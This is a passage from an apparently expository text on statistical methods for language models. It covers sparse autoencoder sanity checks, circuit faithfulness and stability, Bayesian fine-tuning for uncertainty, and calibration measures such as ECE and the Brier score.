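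*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, and randomized parts of the dictionary instead. In one version, each of the 73,728 features started in a random direction, and its overlap with that direction had to stay at 0.8 or more during training. The labels for these features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. The restricted dictionary was also as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

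This version is only partly random, because an overlap of 0.8 still leaves training free to choose 36% of each direction's squared length. Dictionaries whose directions were completely fixed did clearly worse on some tests, explaining 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85% and scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.73 for editing facts. But they did equally well in a test that picks the single best feature for detecting a concept such as a person's profession. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

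Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each list of 100 activations was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, in which some features were much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A sparse autoencoder can therefore fit the activations fairly well and still fail to recover most of the features that produced them.

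### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

A more practical baseline is the linear probe, which is usually a logistic regression with the model's activations as predictors. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher labels prompts as harmful or harmless and fits the regression to predict the labels from the activations. The regression can use dictionary features as predictors instead.

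In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of ordinary linear probes and probes using dictionary features on this task. They tested the probes on new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, and the probes using dictionary features did worse. The team had hoped that a probe using a few readable features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Because of this and related work, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

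*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionary features with logistic regression on the activations across many datasets, under conditions that should favour readable features, such as few labelled examples or many wrong labels. Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression was better under every condition. Dictionary features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods gave no consistent improvement. They also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and accidental correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results.

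Kantamneni and Engels report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, which makes the negative result more credible. But the two comparisons are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the method should be tested on whether it discovers unknown concepts, not on whether it detects known ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a position paper titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, so a probe can only find what the researcher is already looking for. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so the dictionary may contain a concept that nobody had thought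 of.

This distinction is fair, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. A researcher who uses a dictionary to generate ideas can tolerate many bad features, as long as each promising one passes a test on new data. But the experiments with random networks suggest that a readable feature can reveal a real pattern in the text without playing any part in the model's computation. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

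### Faithfulness and what replaces a missing part

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model produces its output, rather than a different process with the same result. A language model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Researchers estimate a circuit's faithfulness by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

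Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the measure using pairs of prompts such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Let M be the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. Then

faithfulness = (change in M with only the circuit active) / (change in M for the full model)

when the prompt changes from "books" to "book". With only the circuit active, all other connections keep the values they had for "books". If M rises from −0.6 to 0.8 in the full model and from −0.6 to 0.66 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 1.26/1.4, or 0.9. A perfect score is 1.

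The ratio is unreliable when the full model hardly responds to the change. If M rises by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 21, although the two increases differ by only 0.2. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 connections whose score was within 0.27 of perfect, while some larger circuits had scores about 80 away from perfect. They conclude that most such extreme scores come from dividing by a very small number, not from the circuit missing something important.

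The score also depends on what replaces the disabled parts. Suppose that a model's score for a singular verb is the sum of two parts. Part A always contributes 5. Part B contributes 3 if the subject is singular and −3 if it is plural, and both kinds of subject are equally common. For a singular subject, the score is 8, and it falls by the following amounts when a researcher disables one part:

| Replacement | Part A disabled | Part B disabled |
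|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 |
| The part's average output | 0 | 3 |
| The part's output for a plural subject | 0 | 6 |

Replacing outputs with zero makes A look more important than B, although A carries no information about the subject. The other two replacements correctly show that A plays no role in telling singular from plural, but they produce different estimates of the size of B's effect. Ji and colleagues used zeros to measure causal effects in Pythia-1B, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages in their sparse models, so the two studies' measures of a component's importance are not directly comparable.

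The choice of replacement also matters in real models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the circuit that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct uses to complete a sentence with a later year than one already mentioned. When they replaced the parts outside the circuit with their average outputs, the circuit had 28 connections and its answer differed from the full model's for 19% of prompts. With outputs from an altered prompt, it had 16 connections, all among the 28, and its answer differed for 20%. With a separate average for each position in the sentence, it had 33 connections and its answer differed for 41%.

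Scores for dictionaries also depend on how activations are removed. One common score compares the performance a model loses when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations with the performance it loses when the activations are removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions of this score for a dictionary of 768 features in GPT-2. The dictionary recovers 91.5% of the lost performance if removal means setting the activations to zero, and 87.6% if it means setting them to their average. The reconstruction is the same in both cases, but it looks better in the first because setting activations to zero harms the model more.

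### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

More than one circuit may be perfectly faithful to the same model. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely. If only the sum of the weights u and v affects the loss, neither weight is identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

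One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could check that at least one input is 1, and then that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and whether the second is 1 and the first is 0, and output 1 if either is true. A mechanistic explanation has to specify which procedure the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

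Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in a network that each gave the right answer for every input after they removed the rest of the network. On average, they could consistently interpret a circuit's neurons as logical operations in 536 ways, which made more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They also started from two candidate procedures and tried to match the steps to neurons. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure, in which changing a step always had the predicted effect on the network's output.

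A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we treat any activation above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1", but with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "both inputs are 1". Both descriptions are accurate, and each can be a step in a different procedure.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. They found no network with exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Training on many tasks might also reduce the number in language models, but nobody has shown that it does. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros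 from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they describe the same procedure in slightly different sets of neurons. Some of the circuits may also be duplicates. If a network computes the same thing twice and either copy is enough, each copy passes the test as a separate circuit, but the full explanation is that the network contains both.

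### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Some researchers had hoped it would, and that these would form a unique, complete list of features that cannot be divided further. The team compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary with 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction. The other features resembled ones already in the smaller dictionary, and adding them usually made the reconstruction worse because it counted the same information twice.

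The larger dictionaries contained features that could be divided further. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to express each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, German, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, but a language model given the parts of a feature picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

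The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, for example one feature for "blue square" instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the true list of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits their task. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders learn different features even when they are the same size and trained on the same data.

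### Does an explanation have to be unique?

An explanation with equally good rivals arguably explains nothing. A mechanistic explanation describes the particular steps by which a network reaches its answer and where in the network they occur. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, they cannot both be entirely true, and the tests give no reason to prefer either. If a researcher then publishes the first one found, which explanation gets reported depends on how the search happened to go. Efron's random forest had the same weakness as an account of prostate cancer, since a second forest did just as well without any of the first one's genes.

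One reply is that science often uses several explanations of the same thing. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different basic quantities to describe a moving object, but make the same predictions. Explanations can also differ in their level of detail. This reply works well for dictionaries of different sizes, because describing an image as a blue square is compatible with describing it as blue and square. It works less well for the small networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

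On the pragmatic view, an explanation needs only to predict what the model will do and allow people to control it. Whether that is enough depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know the effect of suppressing a feature can use any explanation that predicts it correctly. A developer who wants to be sure that a model cannot produce a dangerous answer needs to do more than find one faithful circuit, because another may produce the same answer after the first is disabled.

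Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which of several competing explanations is right. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one circuit in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Testing new predictions is a better way to rule out explanations. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing brackets implied that the model would misjudge long nested lists, and the model did. A rival circuit that implied the opposite would have failed that test, even if the two circuits had agreed on all the original examples.

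### Rerunning circuit discovery

Statisticians can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would vary between samples. They draw cases at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size, then repeat the whole analysis on it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each of three standard tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two of the resulting circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number found in either.

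The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 on individual prompts, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster approximations that researchers normally use, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

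Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but selecting a circuit amplifies the noise that remains. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.10. The weaker connection will have the larger estimate in about 36% of samples. If the circuit can include only one of them, the choice will often change from sample to sample, even though both estimates are fairly precise. Breiman's best five predictors out of 30 are unstable for the same reason.

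The settings of the method can affect the explanation even more than the data do. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, one combination of settings gave the circuit of 28 connections in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and another gave a circuit of ten connections, only three of which were among the 28. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. Instability may come from noise that more data or better approximations would remove, whereas a lack of identifiability means that other explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

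They recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At 0.8, two circuits of 20 connections would share about 18. They also suggest estimating a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single circuit. A simple version would report how often each connection appears, so readers could distinguish a connection found in 95 of the 100 circuits from one found in 40. Shi and others proposed hypothesis tests for faithfulness in 2024, but these evaluate one fixed circuit and do not check whether other data would have produced a different one.

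Ordinary confidence intervals would also help with experiments that intervene on a model. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped an intermediate step, the swap worked in 70% of trials for two Claude models, but they used only 50 prompts. If each prompt counts as one independent trial, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%.

Wu and colleagues have since shown that a better approximation can reduce the instability. Circuit discovery often estimates a connection's importance by changing the prompt gradually from one version to the other. Suppose a connection's activation stays at 0 for the first half of the change and rises to 4 in the second. Each unit of activation adds 1 to the output in the first half and 3 in the second. The usual method multiplies the total change in activation by the average effect, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. The new method adds up the contributions at each stage, which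 gives 0 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 12, the connection's actual contribution. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the usual method's, and often more.

Some variation comes from wording, and better approximations cannot remove it. Wu and colleagues found that language models use different circuits for the same task when the sentence pattern changes. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues had found a much higher average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase those for subject–verb agreement.

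A circuit averaged over several patterns may therefore mix different mechanisms, and an intervention based on it may fail on an untested pattern. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They also examined the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained, where a single compact circuit for each task seemed more likely. Circuits for different patterns overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few neurons for several procedures.

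## Uncertainty about parameters, from standard errors to billions of weights

The bootstrap measures how much a circuit changes with the choice of prompts, with the network's weights held fixed. But the weights are estimates too, because training on other text would have produced different ones. The standard error of a regression coefficient measures this kind of variation. Developers of language models do not report standard errors for billions of weights, and nobody could use such a table. Anyone who relies on a model's answer still needs to know how wrong it may be and whether more data would help.

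### A fair coin, an unknown coin and an obscure date

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of data would improve on a prediction of 50%. For a coin of unknown bias, 50% may also be the best prediction before the first toss. But after 80 heads in 100 tosses, someone who initially considered every bias equally plausible would give heads a probability of 79%. Most of the epistemic uncertainty has gone by then, and the remaining uncertainty about the next toss is nearly all aleatoric.

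The hospital's regression has both kinds of uncertainty. A smoker's estimated risk of 33% reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. The interval of 25% to 43% reflects epistemic uncertainty about the smoking coefficient.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which equation is right. Suppose a machine alternates heads and tails. An analyst who assumes independent tosses will keep predicting a 50% chance of heads, with an ever smaller standard error. Another analyst, whose model lets each result depend on the previous one, will soon predict every toss correctly. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on language model agents, describes a dispute over how to classify this kind of error. Some researchers call it aleatoric because more data would not remove it within the chosen class of models, while others object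 that a better class would remove it.

A common formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of all the models that remain plausible:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each model's prediction + disagreement between the models

The unit is the bit. A 50% prediction has an uncertainty of one bit, and a certain prediction has none. The formula gives different results for three coins that all have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss:

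| | Total | Aleatoric (average) | Epistemic (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every bias equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One toss of the third coin would remove all uncertainty about it, so the formula classifies that uncertainty as entirely epistemic. But Kirchhof and colleagues note that some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by the number of models still plausible. By that measure, the third coin has almost none, because only two models are left. Others measure how far a case lies from the training data. Disagreement is the closest of these measures to a standard error, but it is hard to isolate in practice. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information.

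Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a minor eighteenth-century official. The date is a fixed fact, so the uncertainty is epistemic. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies errors due to missing training data as epistemic. More text about the official would in principle remove the uncertainty, but *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) points out that the training text is often secret or too large to search, so researchers cannot easily check whether it contained the fact. According to that survey, about 62% of existing work measures only total uncertainty.

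The spread of sampled outputs is different again. Suppose that each date is one token, and that the network gives a probability of 40% to one date and 30% to each of two others. Repeated sampling will produce all three. Users can change this spread with a setting called the temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives the leading date about 90% of the time, although it has no more evidence for that date than before. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model.

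The spread of sampled answers also depends on how the user words the question and on whether "12 March" and "March 12th" count as one answer. A method called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. A model's answers can also vary when it isn't missing any knowledge. For example, when asked to simulate a coin toss, it should produce heads half the time. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats variation between samples as a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

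### Statistical models also understate their uncertainty

A standard error usually covers only the epistemic uncertainty within one equation. Chris Chatfield objected in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* (1995) that analysts often choose an equation by looking at the data and then calculate intervals as if they had chosen it beforehand, which makes the intervals too narrow.

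Suppose ten variables have no effect on an outcome, and an analyst reports only the one whose coefficient lies the most standard errors from zero. Its 95% interval contains the true value of zero only if all ten intervals do. If the estimates are independent, this happens in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of samples. Wilkinson and Dallal found a similar problem in 1981 with forward selection, which adds variables to a regression one at a time. In their simulations, a result significant at the 0.1% level by the standard test was really significant only at the 5% level.

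The choice of equation can matter even more when different people make it. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and 58% were not distinguishable from zero. Because all the teams had the same data, sampling error cannot explain these differences. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports that differences in expertise did not explain the variation in this and similar studies, and that no single analysis can reveal this variation.

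Analysts can reveal some of the uncertainty from their own choices with a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of those choices and reports the range of results. Three sets of control variables, two definitions of the outcome and four ways of handling missing data would give 24 estimates. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) argues that results depend at least as much on researchers' decisions as on the data, although published reports seldom reflect this. Comparisons with large models should therefore allow for the uncertainty that a regression's interval leaves out. The regression does at least have a well-defined standard error, which a neural network usually lacks.

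### Why standard errors do not carry over to networks

For a model with several parameters, the Fisher information is a table of numbers, or matrix, with one row and one column per parameter. To get the standard errors, the analyst inverts this matrix and takes the square roots of the numbers on the inverse's diagonal. The inverse exists only if the data determine every parameter.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the data consist of 100 measurements of their sum, each with a standard deviation of 1. All four entries of the information matrix are 100, so its determinant is 100 × 100 − 100 × 100 = 0 and it has no inverse. Neither weight is identifiable, so the standard error of each is infinite, but the standard error of their sum is only 1/√100, or 0.1.

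A Bayesian analyst can keep the calculation finite by adding a prior. If each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, the spread of the weights after seeing the data is given by the matrix

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F is the information matrix and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λ makes the inverse possible. The results for different priors are:

| λ | Standard deviation of u | Standard deviation of u + v |
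|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 0.10 |

The figure for u comes almost entirely from the prior, while the figure for the sum comes from the data. Many weights in a large network are like u, so their individual errors are of no interest. The useful quantity is the uncertainty of a prediction, whose variance is approximately gᵀΣg, where g lists the rate at which the prediction changes with each weight. For a prediction that depends on u + v, g is (1, 1), and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for all three priors.

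For some inputs, predictions have the same problem as weights. If the prediction for a new input depends on u − v, its standard deviation is 1.4, 14 or 141, depending on the prior. Similarly, the uncertainty of a network's prediction on unfamiliar text may depend heavily on assumptions that cannot be checked against the training data.

Size is also a problem. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, point out that a model with 7 billion weights has an information matrix of 7 billion by 7 billion, which no computer can handle. The bootstrap avoids the matrix but requires retraining the whole model on every resampled data set. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that need less computation, and most recent work applies them only to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular task.

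### The Laplace approximation

Bayesian deep learning replaces a single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the training data. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from many settings drawn from the posterior. If three settings give "yes" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75%, and their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

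Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights that need a posterior. It leaves each original table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, and fine-tuning adjusts only the thin tables. If these have a width, or rank, of 8, fine-tuning a 4,096 by 4,096 table involves training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they adjusted about 6 million numbers in total.

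The Laplace approximation treats the log of the posterior as a parabola near its peak, as the standard error does for a likelihood. Yang and colleagues applied it to LoRA as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way, and keep the resulting weights as the centre of the posterior.
2. Estimate the Fisher information of the LoRA weights and add the prior's λ. Even 6 million weights would need a matrix with 36 trillion entries, so the method treats each layer separately and compresses its part of the matrix.
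3. Use the equivalent of gᵀΣg to convert uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the score of each possible answer.
4. Draw many sets of scores from this distribution, convert each to probabilities, and average them.

The last step makes the model less confident when the scores are uncertain. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 4 in favour of "yes" corresponds to a probability of 98%. If that score has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 87%.

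Yang and colleagues tested the method on Winogrande, where a model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. After ordinary fine-tuning on 640 examples, the model was right 67% of the time and had a calibration error of 31 percentage points, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. The Laplace approximation reduced the error to 2 points with no real change in accuracy. It added 1 to 5% to training memory and about 10% to training time, and Yang and colleagues estimate that a single calculation at the end would add only 1% to the time.

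Later results are much less favourable. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared several methods on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Laplace approximation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 8 points to 43. The model was right 88% of the time, so most of this error must come from underconfidence. The method also needed far more memory than the others when making predictions, and its demands grew quickly with model size.

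Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and those settings may not suit the newer models. They suspect that poor curvature estimates explain the Laplace approximation's weak results in another test with very little data. Whatever the cause, a method that can make a good model so underconfident needs checking on held-out data. This removes an advantage that Yang and colleagues had claimed for the Laplace approximation, that it does not require such data.

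### Ensembles and learned noise

A simpler method is an ensemble, in which the developer fine-tunes the model several times with different random seeds, runs all the versions on each question, and averages their probabilities. Ten versions take ten times as much training, storage and computation per answer. This is practical with LoRA, since a typical training run in Samplawski and colleagues' experiments took 5 to 20 minutes, but pre-training a large model ten times would be impractical.

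In most of these tests, ensembles improved calibration only modestly. Combining three versions of Llama 2 reduced the calibration error on the smaller Winogrande set from 31 points to 25. The improvement was probably limited because the versions share pre-trained weights and fine-tuning data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Changing the seed also shows only how much the result depends on chance in training, not how much it would change with a different sample.

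A third approach, used by BLoB, learns the spread of the weights during fine-tuning. BLoB gives each number in one of the two thin tables a mean and a variance, and adds random noise of that size at every training step. If noise in a weight makes the predictions much worse, training reduces that weight's variance. Weights that the data hardly constrain stay close to the prior. BLoB then averages predictions over ten random draws of the weights, so each answer takes about ten times as much computation as one from an ordinary model, although training happens only once.

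Samplawski and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which is not Bayesian. It finds the one temperature that makes the model's probabilities fit a set of held-out examples best, and then uses that temperature for every question. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

| | ARC-Challenge (1,119 training examples) | Winogrande (160) | Winogrande (10,234) |
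|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.9 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 6.5 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 42.9 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 3.0 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |

Newer variants try to reduce computation or improve the estimates. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report calibration errors up to 84% lower than those of ordinary LoRA, using about 1.2 times the training compute, in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) models uncertainty about which of the adapter's few dimensions should be active, instead of uncertainty about millions of separate weights. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, found that their uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors better than an ensemble's did, but in predicting the properties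 of materials, not in language tasks.

The 84% figure is a best case, and a large percentage reduction is easier to achieve when the original model is badly calibrated. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the smallest Qwen3 model's error on ARC-Challenge from 36 points to 8, or by 77%.

### Are Bayesian methods worth the cost?

Yang and colleagues argue for using Bayesian methods in fine-tuning rather than pre-training. Pre-training uses so much text that the resulting models are already reasonably well calibrated, and adding computation at that stage is very expensive. Fine-tuning often uses only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, tends to make models overconfident, and requires little enough computation that adding more is practical.

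Samplawski and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that the usual tests show a benefit from Bayesian methods. On ARC-Challenge, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. The model had almost nothing to learn from the training data, so the Bayesian methods were mainly a complicated way to adjust its confidence. They conclude that a developer who only wants good calibration should probably collect some held-out examples and use temperature scaling. In their Winogrande results, the advantage of Bayesian methods also shrank as the training data grew.

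Part of this comparison unfairly favours temperature scaling. On Winogrande, it used 30,164 held-out examples to set the temperature, even when the model had only 160 for training. A developer with that many labelled examples would use most of them for training. When Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same small held-out set, a fifth of the training data, the Laplace approximation had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of six data sets. But temperature scaling did as well as BLoB on ARC-Challenge, where it used only 299 held-out examples.

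Temperature scaling is also limited because it applies the same adjustment to every input, even if it improves calibration on familiar questions. Given two yes-or-no questions, it can never change which one the model answers more confidently. A Bayesian method can lower its confidence specifically on inputs where plausible settings of the weights give different predictions, so it can, at least in principle, distinguish the fair coin from the unknown one.

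To test whether this is useful, Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical images and asked a model yes-or-no questions about them. Ordinary fine-tuned models remained confident in their wrong answers, while several of the Bayesian methods became much less certain, but temperature scaling was again competitive. Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where the computer chooses which examples people should label next. Starting from ten labelled examples, it repeatedly added the ten on which the sampled models disagreed most. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation gave the correct answers higher probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning did. The improvement may not come from selecting better examples, because the Bayesian methods also calculate their final probabilities differently.

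Bayesian fine-tuning is therefore most worthwhile when labelled data are scarce and someone can act on the uncertainty, for example by labelling more cases or referring a patient to a specialist. The extra computation is hard to justify for a familiar task with enough held-out data.

Neither use provides a standard error for all of a language model's output. The methods tested here treat the pre-trained weights as fixed and describe only the uncertainty that fine-tuning adds. If the original training text omitted the official's birthday or gave it wrongly, all ten members of an ensemble start with the same gap or error and may agree on the same wrong date.

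## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct, as should 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. Similarly, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. Anyone with the right answers to a set of questions can check a model's calibration on them without examining its weights.

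### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

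A low ECE is not enough to make stated confidence useful. This model got 135 of 200 answers right. If it had stated 67.5% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but users could not tell from the confidence which answers to check. Confidence also needs discrimination, the tendency for right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC (called the AUC in the clinical studies) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

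The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. A model that is right 95% of the time when it states 85% confidence, and 85% of the time when it states 95%, has an ECE of zero if the two confidence levels occur equally often and fall in the same bin.

The Brier score needs no bins and reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is

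(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, so the best policy is to state the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The 200 answers give these results:

| Stated confidence for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.075 | 0.59 | 0.225 |
| 67.5% for both | 0 | 0.50 | 0.219 |
| 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.214 |

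The overconfident model gets a slightly worse Brier score than one that always states the same confidence, even though its confidence carries some information. Lowering its 90% figures to 75% gives the best score of the three. The Brier score also depends on how often a model is right, so comparing scores is fair only when the models answer the same questions.

### Why a token's probability is not confidence in an answer

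A language model already computes a probability for every token, and this can serve as its confidence on a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single token such as "B". The answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording can be lower than the probability of the answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model gives the first token a 50% chance of being "Paris", 30% of being "The" and 20% of being "It". If every continuation names Paris, the model always gives the same answer, but no single wording has a probability above 50%.

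Long answers make the problem worse. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 12%, even if its content is well established. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but can hide a low probability on the token that matters. In "He was born on 12 March", the grammar makes "was", "born" and "on" highly probable, and only the date affects whether the sentence is true.

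Many commercial models do not show users token probabilities, so researchers have developed other ways to obtain a confidence score. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that implements many of them.

### Asking, sampling and probing

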